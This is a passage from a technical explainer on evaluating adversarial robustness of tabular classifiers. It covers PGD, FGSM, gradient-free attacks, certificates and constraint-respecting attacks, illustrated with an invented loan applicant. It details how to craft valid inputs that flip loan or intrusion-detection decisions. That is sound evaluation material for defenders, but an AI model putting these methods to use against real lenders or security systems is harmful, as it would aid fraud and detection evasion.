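TabICL was an exception on the other dataset, CIC-IDS2017. The gap between the attack's success rate and that of noise was 35.1 points at a radius of 0.05 but only 0.6 at 0.5. Reporting only the attack's high success rate at 0.5 would have hidden the fact that almost any disturbance of that size had the same effect.

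The comparison slightly favours the attack, because noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε moves each feature by half the radius on average, whereas an attacker can use the full radius everywhere. Moving each feature up or down by the full radius at random would be a stricter test. But Nassiri and colleagues optimised their perturbations against a neural network trained to imitate each model, so a more direct attack might have widened the gap. They also allowed every feature to change freely, and do not claim that real network traffic could produce all the altered rows.

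### What L2, L1 and L0 limits would permit

At a corner of the L-infinity ball, all n features have moved by ε, so the perturbation has an L2 length of ε√n, an L1 length of εn and an L0 count of n. At a radius of 0.1, these three values are 1, 10 and 100 for 100 features, and 10, 1,000 and 10,000 for 10,000 features.

An L2 or L1 limit applies to the combined change across all the features, so the attacker has to decide how to divide that change among them. For a linear score, the best attack under an L2 limit changes each feature in proportion to its weight, while the best attack under an L1 limit changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight. The table applies both limits to the loan applicant, first at 0.1 and then at the smallest value that includes the best corner of the L-infinity box.

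| Norm | Largest shift at a limit of 0.1 | Size of the best corner | Largest shift at a limit of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| L2 | 0.34 | 0.224 | 0.75 |
| L1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

At a limit of 0.1, only the L-infinity attacker gets the loan. If the L1 and L2 limits are large enough to include the corner of the L-infinity box, where every feature changes by the full 0.1, they permit more damage than the box does because they also allow large changes to income. The L2 attacker would raise income by about 99,000 and the L1 attacker by 250,000.

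An L0 limit caps the number of changed features but not the size of the changes. An applicant who may change only one feature could report any income above about 97,000 or claim to have a mortgage, which adds 0.7 to the score. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 rules out both changes.

Researchers sometimes multiply an L-infinity radius by √n, where n is the number of features, to get a comparable L2 limit, as *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) does. The resulting L2 ball contains every perturbation the L-infinity limit allows, but also many that it rules out. With 10,000 features and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the L2 limit is 10, which would let one min-max scaled feature move by ten times its range if nothing else kept it between 0 and 1.

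An attacker with a limit on total change can often succeed without changing any one feature by much. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* tests this on image classifiers by keeping the L1 limit fixed and adding a cap on each coordinate. In all 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under caps ranging from 2/255 to 32/255. The median was 97%, partly because the study chose each cap as the tightest that met the 95% threshold, so the size of the caps is more informative. With these caps, the median largest change to a coordinate fell by about 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many coordinates.

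However, the cap has to apply while the attack runs. One attack succeeded on only 3.8% of images when it ran without a cap and its largest changes were trimmed afterwards, but on 91.9% when the cap applied throughout. Some classifiers trained to resist attacks were also harder to fool with spread-out changes.

These capped attackers had far less freedom than an L-infinity limit alone would give them. On the small colour images, the L1 limit capped the total absolute change at 4. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so a limit of 32/255 on each number alone would allow a total of about 385.

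### Features that normally move together

The box is a product of separate intervals, one for each feature, so it ignores correlations between features. In the lender's data, people with more open accounts presumably tend to have more accounts in total. But at the corner where the applicant is approved, the number of open accounts has fallen from 6 to 3 while the total has risen from 8 to 12. Such a customer could exist, but the two changes together go against the usual pattern.

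Ignoring the correlation makes the worst-case shift larger. If the two account features had to rise or fall together by the same scaled amount, they could add at most 0.05 to the score instead of 0.15. The largest total shift would then be 0.5, which would still reverse this refusal but not one with a score of −0.55. Some corners also combine values that no applicant could have, such as 9 open accounts with only 4 accounts in total.

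The same difficulty arises in robust optimisation, where engineers and planners look for decisions that hold up under the worst values of uncertain quantities. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022) describes the box as the most conservative of the sets it considers, because every quantity can take its extreme value at once, and says the resulting designs are generally too cautious. One alternative lets only a fixed number of quantities reach their extremes together. If that number is two, the loan applicant could change income and the number of open accounts, which would bring the score exactly to zero and leave the refusal in place, but allowing a third change would get the applicant approved. As *Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Scenario-Induced Uncertainty Sets* (2021) points out, this alternative doesn't capture correlations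 either.

An attack that breaks the usual correlations between features may be easier for a defender to notice. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* reports that a one-step attack on Adult, a tabular dataset, produced rows that visibly departed from the original data. It argues that norm limits often produce such outliers because they don't preserve these correlations.

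An attack can succeed even if it preserves correlations. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for particle physics that keeps each feature's distribution, and the correlations between pairs of features, almost unchanged across a whole dataset. On a 30-feature task, separating signs of the Higgs boson from background events, it changed the model's answer on an average of 89% of inputs over ten runs. The attack has no L-infinity limit on individual events, so some features may move much further than a box of radius 0.1 would allow. An individual event can also look unusual when the dataset's correlations have hardly changed.

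## Finding the worst input in the box

For a linear score, an attacker can find the worst input from the signs of the weights. In most other models, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the rest, so the attacker has to search the box. Trying every corner is infeasible with more than a few dozen features, and the worst point may not be at a corner.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

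The usual search follows the gradient of the loss, which is a list of slopes g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as one feature rises. Close to the original input, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

This has the same form as the linear score, with slopes in place of weights, so the best move is again the full radius on every feature, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

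d = ε × sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because it computes the gradient only once. For the invented lender's linear model, the approximation is exact, and a single step moves the applicant to the corner of the box that the model approves.

On a neural network, the method gives only a guess at the worst input, though often a good one. With a radius of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, it made Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassify 87% of them, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong answers.

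The one-step method always moves the full radius, so it can overshoot. Suppose moving one feature by d changes the loss by d(0.12 − d), and the radius is 0.1. The loss peaks at d = 0.06, where the gain is 0.0036, but the method moves to d = 0.1, where the gain is only 0.002. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) saw a similar limit on Inception v3 in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The one-step method halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest radii, starting at two grey levels, but raising the radius to 32 did little further damage. Repeating the method in small steps worked better at radii below 48 grey levels.

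### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The repeated version, usually with the option of a random start, is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker actually climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. The procedure is:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and take its sign for each feature.
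3. Move each feature by a small step α, up if the sign is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip each feature to the box, so that anything above xᵢ + ε becomes xᵢ + ε and anything below xᵢ − ε becomes xᵢ − ε.
5. Clip each feature to its legal range, such as 0 to 1 for min-max scaled data.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the model's answer changes.
7. Keep the best point from the whole search, which may not be the last one.

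The "projection" in the name is step 4. Projecting a point z means replacing it with the nearest permitted point p, the one that minimises

(z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + … + (zₙ − pₙ)²

Each term contains one feature, and in a box each feature has its own interval. The nearest point therefore takes, for each feature separately, the nearest value in that feature's interval, which is what clipping does. Under an L2 limit the features would not separate, and the attacker would have to shrink the whole perturbation at once. Kurakin and colleagues combine steps 4 and 5 in one formula for images with intensities from 0 to 255:

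new value = min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, zᵢ))

The applicant's scaled age is 0.2, so with a radius of 0.1 it can rise to at most 0.3. If the search starts at 0.2 with a step of 0.03 and the slope stays positive, the first three steps raise the age to 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29. The fourth would raise it to 0.32, which is clipped to 0.3.

| Round | Value before clipping | Value after clipping | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
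| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 33.6 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 36 |

Age reaches the edge of the box in the fourth round and stays there as long as the slope is positive. From a random start near the opposite edge, getting there would take up to seven rounds. The legal range matters when an attacker wants to lower the applicant's income, which starts at 0.06. Income reaches zero after two rounds and stops there, although the box alone would allow −0.04.

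If the slope changes sign at the wall, age drops back to 0.27 and may then return to 0.30, over and over. With a fixed step and no memory of earlier rounds, each point determines the next, so a search that returns to an old point will repeat forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that such cycles are common, and that stopping a search once it returned to an old point cut the number of rounds by up to 96% without changing any result. A cycle shows only that this search will fail, and the attacker can still try another start.

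### The min-max formulation

PGD also has a role in training. Mądry and colleagues' aim of making the average worst-case loss small can be written, with θ for the model's parameters, as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimisation outside them. To train a model, Mądry and colleagues run PGD on each batch of inputs and then update the parameters as if the altered inputs were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. They acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks, but the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily during training.

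Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner search. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks at large radii, the networks learned to handle those inputs but had no resistance to PGD.

To investigate how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, often far apart, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but concede that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist.

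### Why a failed attack proves little

Anyone can check a misclassified point found by PGD by running the model on it. But if PGD finds none, the box may contain none or the search may have missed one, and the evaluator can't tell which from the result alone. Measured accuracy therefore depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. At a radius of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' most robust digit classifier was right on 95.6% of images under the one-step method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Its true robust accuracy could be lower still.

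A defence can also make the gradient useless without making the model safer within the box. Suppose the lender rounds income to the nearest thousand before it reaches the model. Small changes in income then usually have no effect, so the computed slope is zero and PGD does not change income. An attacker can get round this by keeping the rounding when running the model but ignoring it when computing the slope. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this technique and others like it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from one leading conference, found that seven relied on unhelpful gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially.

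An attack can fail because of the loss it uses. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that if a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In one such model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD had no effect. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, was enough to make the attack work.

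Their remedy has two main parts. The first, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the radius, halves it when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. The second is a loss that divides the gap between the right class's score and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. They combined these with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, in a package called AutoAttack. In tests on more than 50 published models, it reduced the robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10%. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), accuracy under AutoAttack is still the main figure in robustness benchmarks. A lender can't use all of AutoAttack unmodified on a model that only approves or refuses, because such a model has no third-highest score.

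The adaptive step may not always be better. Doldo and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with plain PGD, which used a step of a quarter of the radius, on seven defended image classifiers, and plain PGD was the stronger attack on five. An evaluator can run both and count an input as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

### A PGD attack that could not reach the wall

Rajhans and Khawarey found that PGD looked weaker than the one-step method, which should not happen when the search is run well. They summarise each attack with a robustness index, the model's average accuracy over all radii from 0 to 0.3, so a higher index means a weaker attack. In their follow-up study of the same year, a neural network that detects phishing pages scored 0.610 under the one-step method and 0.725 under PGD. A security team that saw only the PGD figure would overestimate its model's robustness.

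The settings explain most of this. In the original study, PGD took ten steps of 0.01 at every radius, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10. At a radius of 0.3, that is only a third of the distance to the edge of the box, while the one-step method moved the full distance. If PGD started from the original input, it would have produced exactly the same altered inputs at every radius from 0.1 to 0.3.

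The original study's accuracy figures fit this well. The phishing model classified about 91% of unaltered inputs correctly. At a radius of 0.3, its accuracy was 30% under the one-step method but about 72% under PGD. If accuracy under PGD fell in a straight line to 72% at a radius of 0.1 and then stayed there, the index would be 0.75, close to the 0.76 that Rajhans and Khawarey reported in the study.

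In the follow-up, they kept ten steps and varied the step size. These are the results for a network trained on UNSW-NB15, a collection of network-traffic records:

| Attack | Furthest it can move a feature | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| One-step method | the full radius | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | the full radius | 0.679 |
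| PGD, step 0.1 | the full radius | 0.674 |

PGD beats the one-step method only at the step sizes that let it reach the wall at every radius.

Rajhans and Khawarey blame the clipping instead, but their explanation is inconsistent with the arithmetic. At a radius of 0.033, four steps of 0.01 are enough to reach the edge of the box, and clipping then holds the feature there, whereas they argue that repeated clipping keeps PGD from reaching it. At a radius of 0.3, ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of the radius, not all of it as they say, so no clipping to the box happens. The problem can occur on any kind of data when the steps are too short, although they describe it as specific to standardised tables.

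Their advice is to set the step size to the radius divided by the number of steps. This is much better than a fixed step of 0.01, but a feature reaches the edge of the box only if every step moves it in the same direction. Kurakin and colleagues allowed for this by taking up to 25% more steps than the distance required. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3, enough to travel 0.4.

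### Decision trees have no slope to follow

Longer steps don't help if the gradient is zero everywhere. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and returns the same output for every input that follows the same path. Its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, so its output has more and smaller jumps but is still flat between them.

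The ZOO attack (short for zeroth-order optimisation) estimates slopes without access to the model's internals. It moves a feature slightly up and slightly down, and compares the two outputs:

estimated slope = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

Suppose the lender uses a single tree that approves incomes above 40,000. For the applicant on 30,000, changing the income by 50 in either direction still gives "refuse", so the estimated slope is zero. The attack therefore doesn't move, even though the box allows an income of 80,000, which the tree would approve.

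Rajhans and Khawarey found this failure on a large scale in their follow-up. Their XGBoost model for phishing classified 98.1% of unaltered inputs correctly and had a robustness index of 0.980 under ZOO, so the attack achieved almost nothing. Under Square Attack the index was 0.362. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that make the model's answer worse, so it needs no slopes and can jump across thresholds. The index differed by more than 0.5 between the two attacks on all four of their datasets. Giving ZOO ten times as many rounds did not change its result on the phishing data.

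Random forests average the outputs of many trees, which usually makes the steps in the surface finer, and ZOO did somewhat better against them. The phishing forest had an index of 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predicted labels, did about as well as Square Attack on that forest. It did much worse on a forest trained on UNSW-NB15, where the index was 0.844 under HopSkipJump and 0.184 under Square Attack. An evaluator of tree models should therefore run at least one attack that doesn't estimate slopes, and preferably more than one.

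### Exact search

An exact method either finds a misclassified point in a given box or proves that none exists. This is easy for a single decision tree because each answer applies to a region that is itself a box. The evaluator lists the regions that overlap the attacker's box and checks their answers. With hundreds of trees, the evaluator must consider combinations of regions, one from each tree, and the number of combinations can be enormous.

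For neural networks, a common exact method is mixed-integer programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Many networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum a of their inputs and output h = max(0, a). This rule has a kink at zero, so it isn't linear, but a switch z that must be either 0 or 1 can represent it. If a can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero) within the box, the constraints are

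h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uz, h ≤ a − l(1 − z)

The constraints force h to equal a when z = 1 and zero when z = 0. The box adds two linear constraints for each feature, xᵢ − ε ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε. The evaluator then uses a solver to find the largest value of the wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If this maximum is above zero, the solver returns an input that fools the model, and if it is below zero, no such input exists in the box.

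The number of switches makes the problem hard. Fifty undecided units allow 2⁵⁰ settings, about a thousand trillion. Solvers avoid trying them all by calculating an upper limit for a whole group of settings and discarding the group if that limit is below zero, but they can still run out of time. A smaller radius helps because more units stay on one side of zero throughout the box and need no switch.

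### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no input in the box changes the model's answer. A completed exact search can provide one, but methods that need less computation calculate only a limit on how far the output could move. For the lender's linear model, the largest possible shift in the score is the radius times 6, the sum of the absolute weights. At a radius of 0.05, the applicant's score of −0.4 can rise by at most 0.3, to −0.1, which proves that every input in the box gets a refusal.

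For a neural network, the evaluator can do the same calculation layer by layer, passing a range for each unit on to the next layer. The ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation ignores how units vary together. If two units both copy a feature that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference between them is always zero, but subtracting their ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. As a result, this fast check can fail to certify a box that is safe.

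Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose that, out of 100 test inputs, a model classifies 90 correctly, a certificate proves 40 of those robust, and an attack succeeds on 35 others. The remaining 15 are undecided, so the model's robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. Exact search on those 15 would narrow the range.

Other certificates, such as those from randomised smoothing, are statistical. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including randomised smoothing, could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Doldo and colleagues recommend still attacking certified models, because the code that produces the certificate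 may contain errors.

A certificate covers every point in the box, including applicants who could not exist, so it guarantees more than the lender needs and can be ruled out by an impossible applicant. At a radius of 0.07, the applicant's score can rise by 0.42, just enough for approval, so no certificate exists. But that attack sets the mortgage input to 0.07, a value no real applicant could have. With the mortgage input fixed at zero, the score can rise by only 0.371, and the applicant is still refused. A certificate also doesn't show that the model's answer is right.

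### Checking that the search was strong enough

The quickest check is to multiply the step size by the number of steps. The result should be well above the radius, and at least twice the radius if the search starts from random points. The evaluator should then double the number of steps, try several step sizes and add new starting points until the robust accuracy stops falling. Levelling off is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the search has found the worst input, because Croce and Hein found that PGD often settles at a mediocre loss whatever its step size.

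Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of a search that has gone wrong:

- The one-step method does better than PGD.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors in boxes where the gradient search found none.
- A much larger radius doesn't make the attack much more successful.

Rajhans and Khawarey's first PGD results show the first and last of these symptoms.

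A very large radius gives a clear test. On features scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can move every feature of every input to 0.5. The model must then give these identical inputs the same answer, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. Mądry and colleagues used this reasoning against a published defence whose evaluators had tried only the one-step method and reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

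Passing these checks with an attack's default settings isn't enough for a new defence or an unusual kind of data. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to work out why a defence might stop existing attacks, then design an attack based on the answer. Even two versions of PGD that both keep inputs within a dataset's rules can give very different results. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), one neural network trained on loan data kept its full 68.3% accuracy under an older version with a simpler step rule, but fell to 0.2% under one that adapted its step size. If the model is small enough, the evaluator can also run an exact search on a few dozen of the inputs that survived and count how many have an adversarial example that the attack missed.

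## Removing impossible inputs from the box

At a min-max radius of 0.1, the loan applicant's box contains impossible applicants, such as one with 9 open accounts out of a total of 4, or one with a mortgage value of 0.1. An attack that ends at one of these points reveals something about the model, but no applicant could use it.

The usual way to remove impossible inputs is to add validity constraints, which are conditions that every real input satisfies. The attacker can then choose only inputs in the box that satisfy every constraint.

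*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) applies the same idea without a fixed radius. It searches for the smallest L2 change that reverses the model's prediction while satisfying every constraint, each written in the form g(x) ≤ b.

Constraints only remove points from the box, so a model's true robust accuracy over the valid part is at least as high as over the whole box. Measured accuracies don't always follow this rule, because constraints also make the attacker's search harder.

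### Four kinds of constraint

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, designed a small language for writing constraints. A basic rule either compares two expressions, with a sign such as = or ≤, or requires a feature to take one of a list of values. "And" and "or" combine basic rules into longer ones. An expression can contain constants, features and the original values of features, joined by the four arithmetic operations.

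This can express four kinds of constraint, shown here for the loan applicant. The age rule assumes the lender checks identity documents.

| Kind | Rule | Effect on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Unchangeable feature | age = original age | leaves only 30, instead of 24 to 36 |
| Range | income ≥ 0 | removes incomes from −20,000 up to 0 |
| Type | mortgage is 0 or 1; accounts are whole numbers | leaves only 0 for the mortgage |
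| Relation | open accounts ≤ accounts in total | removes 15 of the 63 whole-number pairs |

Because the language includes original values, it can also express one-way rules. In the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used, an attacker can add network connections but cannot reduce their number, so the rule is "connections ≥ original connections". The language expresses if-then rules with "or". For example, the rule that a web address containing "http" must also contain a slash becomes "no 'http' or at least one slash".

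Relations can remove far more of the box than the accounts rule does. Simonetto and colleagues' credit data include the monthly instalment I, the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T, which must satisfy

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14, and any other instalment is wrong for that loan. The valid combinations of amount, term, rate and instalment therefore form a thin surface inside the box, and an attack that changes the four features independently will almost never produce a point on that surface.

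### What the constraints take from the loan applicant

Holding the mortgage at 0 reduces the largest possible shift in the applicant's score from 0.60 to 0.53. The score can still rise from −0.4 to 0.13, which flips the decision. The other four values at the best corner are whole numbers within their ranges, and having 3 open accounts out of 12 satisfies the accounts rule.

If the applicant cannot change age either, the largest shift is 0.45 and the lender still approves the loan, with a score of 0.05. The refusal stands only if the applicant also cannot change the total number of accounts. The remaining two features can then add exactly 0.4, which brings the score to zero, and the lender approves only scores above zero.

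The accounts rule does not hinder this applicant, who wants fewer open accounts and more in total, but it would hinder an attacker who wanted to lower the score. Without the rule, that attacker would choose 9 open accounts and 4 in total, and the two features would lower the score by 0.15. With the rule, the attacker's best choice is 9 open accounts and 9 in total, which lowers the score by only 0.0875. That point is not a corner of the box, so the signs of the weights no longer give the worst valid input, even for a linear model.

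### Adding a penalty to the loss

Some constraints are easy to build into PGD, the step-by-step gradient search. The attacker can leave unchangeable features alone, clip the others to their ranges and round those that must be whole numbers. Relations between features are harder to enforce because the permitted values of one feature depend on the others.

An attack that ignores which inputs are possible can be useless. Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD on two neural networks, one for credit decisions and one for detecting botnets. It fooled the credit model on 22.2% of inputs and the botnet model on all of them, but none of the altered inputs were valid. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, to look for valid points near PGD's results. On the botnet data, the solver made every input valid, but none of them fooled the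 model any more.

Their alternative, constrained PGD (CPGD), includes the constraints in the search from the start. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the input satisfies the rule and grows as the input moves further from satisfying it:

- For a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b).
- For a = b, it is the absolute difference between a and b.
- For a list of permitted values, it is the distance to the nearest one.
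- For two rules joined by "and", the penalties add up.
- For two rules joined by "or", only the smaller penalty counts.

An applicant with 9 open accounts out of 4 has a penalty of 5 under the accounts rule. The attack then looks for the point in the permitted region that maximises

L(x', y) − (sum of the penalties at x')

A penalty discourages invalid inputs but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the attacker who wants to lower the applicant's score has reached 9 open accounts out of 9. Removing one account from the total lowers the score by another 0.0125. If the penalty is 0.01 per missing account, the attacker still gains by breaking the rule, and the attack ends at 9 open accounts out of 4. If the penalty is 0.02 per account, the attack stops at 9 out of 9.

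CPGD produced valid inputs that fooled the credit model in 9.85% of cases and none that fooled the botnet model. Simonetto and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, MoEvA2, which succeeded on 97.5% of the credit inputs and every botnet input. It starts with copies of the original input, which is valid, then repeatedly mixes and mutates them. It keeps the versions that do best on three goals: a wrong answer, a small change and few broken rules.

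### Repairing the input after each step

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* introduced the CAPGD attack in 2024, which keeps the penalties and adds a repair after every step. When a rule requires a feature to equal an expression, the repair recalculates that feature from the others. If the attack lowers the loan in the example above from 10,000 to 9,500, the repair changes the instalment from 332.14 to 315.54.

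The repair covers only rules of the form "feature = expression". A rule such as "open accounts ≤ accounts in total" still depends on the penalty. The repair also comes after the attack has pulled the input back within the size limit, so it can push a feature beyond that limit again. A final check therefore accepts a result only if it is valid, misclassified and within the limit.

An older attack, FENCE, uses a similar idea. It groups dependent features into families and updates them together. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) ranks it among the attacks that handle the most types of constraint.

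### Projecting onto rules mined from data

Penalties and repairs both need somebody to write down the rules. CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, instead extracts them from the training data as denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that cannot all hold together. Each constraint compares the altered row with a real row. Suppose one of the lender's customers has 5 accounts, all open. No applicant can have 5 or fewer accounts in total and more than 5 open, so a rule based on that customer would reject a row with 4 accounts in total and 9 open.

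To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compare only the same feature across two rows. CaFA therefore can't directly encode the rule "open accounts ≤ total accounts", though many comparisons with particular customers might approximate it. They also allow a violation rate of up to 1%, so that one corrupted record doesn't eliminate a useful rule.

CaFA first runs a version of PGD that respects types and ranges. If the result breaks a mined rule, a solver looks for a valid point nearby. To avoid undoing the attack, CaFA searches for the smallest number of features it must let the solver change, starting with those that satisfy the fewest rules.

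That aim is only partly met. Before projection, CaFA's basic attack caused a neural network that detects phishing pages to misclassify 99.8% of inputs, but only 19.3% were both misclassified and valid. Projection raised the valid share from 19.4% to 88.5% and lowered the misclassified share to 78.5%, and after it 67.0% of inputs were both.

Changing fewer features helped even without mined rules. When Ben-Tov and colleagues added a procedure that freezes the least useful features one by one, the share of inputs that were both valid and misclassified before projection rose from 19.3% to 47.4%. The original input satisfies the constraints, so an attack that changes fewer features has fewer chances to violate one, but an L-infinity limit gives the attacker no reason to change fewer features.

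### How to score an invalid result

An evaluator has to decide how to score an impossible input that fools the model. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts it as correctly classified, so the attack fails. This makes sense if the system checks its inputs. In *TabularBench*, a benchmark of neural networks for tabular data, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy describe a system that quarantines any input that breaks a constraint and returns a rejection. If a lender's software has no such check and accepts feature values directly from outside, an impossible input could still get a loan approved.

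Under this scoring rule, robust accuracy can also be high either because the model resists valid attacks or because the attack produces nothing valid. Plain PGD fooled the model on every input in the botnet data, but the model would still get a perfect score because none of the results were valid. Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 framework separates these cases by reporting three figures: the share of inputs for which the attack found a valid result within the limit, the share for which it fooled the model with or without validity, and the share for which it did both. Any published robust accuracy under constraints should include these three figures.

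### What the 2024 attacks found

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* compared CPGD, CAPGD and the genetic search on five neural network architectures. Some of its results follow, with accuracy in per cent. They cover only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as loans the lender should refuse.

| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
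| Credit, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

CPGD's short steps probably partly explain why it had no effect on the RLN credit model. Its step size starts at a tenth of the limit and, in a ten-round run, shrinks tenfold each round. If every step has exactly that length, the whole search covers only about 11% of the permitted distance. Rajhans and Khawarey's PGD had the same fault.

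Longer steps don't fully explain CAPGD's results, though. It also uses momentum, a random second starting point and the repair. It still reduced the RLN model's accuracy to 1.1% without its adaptive step size, and to 5.3% without the repair. Leaving out the repair mattered only on the credit data, perhaps because of formulas like the one for the instalment.

On the botnet data, neither gradient attack had any effect on any of the five networks. But the genetic search reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero, so the failure of the gradient attacks doesn't show that the networks are robust. With ten times as many rounds, the search also reduced the accuracy of RLN and VIME to zero, while the other two networks still withstood it.

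The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses the slower genetic search only on inputs where CAPGD fails. It matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

The experiments used an L2 limit of 0.5, so none of these figures apply to a box of radius 0.1. If the features are min-max scaled, as in the 2021 framework, this limit lets a single feature move by half its range. The paper uses L2 because it suits both numerical and categorical features. With min-max scaling, however, flipping a yes-or-no feature is an L2 change of 1, so both the 0.5 limit and the box rule it out.

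### Later benchmarks and the 2025 review

*TabularBench* applied CAA to more than 200 models on five datasets, again under an L2 limit. Its main finding for evaluators is that, among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints had no relation to robustness when the constraints applied. A lender who chose a model by its robustness to plain PGD could therefore easily choose one that is vulnerable to attacks that satisfy the constraints.

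Simonetto and colleagues also conclude that ignoring constraints makes models look more robust than they are, even though an attacker without constraints has more options. The scoring probably explains this. If an attack that ignores the constraints produces mostly invalid inputs, and each one counts as a failed attack, those inputs raise the model's robustness score.

Training on attacked inputs often helped. It raised a TabTransformer credit model's accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3%. But it can also severely reduce accuracy on inputs that haven't been attacked. The STG credit model's accuracy on these fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's fell to zero.

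Most research on tabular attacks still covers only some of the constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 44 considered whether their altered inputs were feasible. Among all the studies, 33 accounted for unchangeable features, 38 for ranges and types, and 28 for relations between features, but only 13 covered all three.

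Fourteen of the studies used hand-written rules, and five extracted rules automatically. Others used generative models, which learn to produce realistic rows, to try to satisfy the constraints without explicit rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues are sceptical of this approach, citing a finding that up to 99% of the rows from such models can break constraints.

### Do constraints protect a model?

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) argued that they do. The researchers mined rules from network-traffic and phishing data with an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that any row in the data contradicts. Suppose two yes-or-no features are always both 0 or both 1. Rows with two 0s contradict the rule "at least one is 1", and rows with two 1s contradict "at least one is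 0", so the algorithm deletes both rules. The rules that remain require the two features to be equal.

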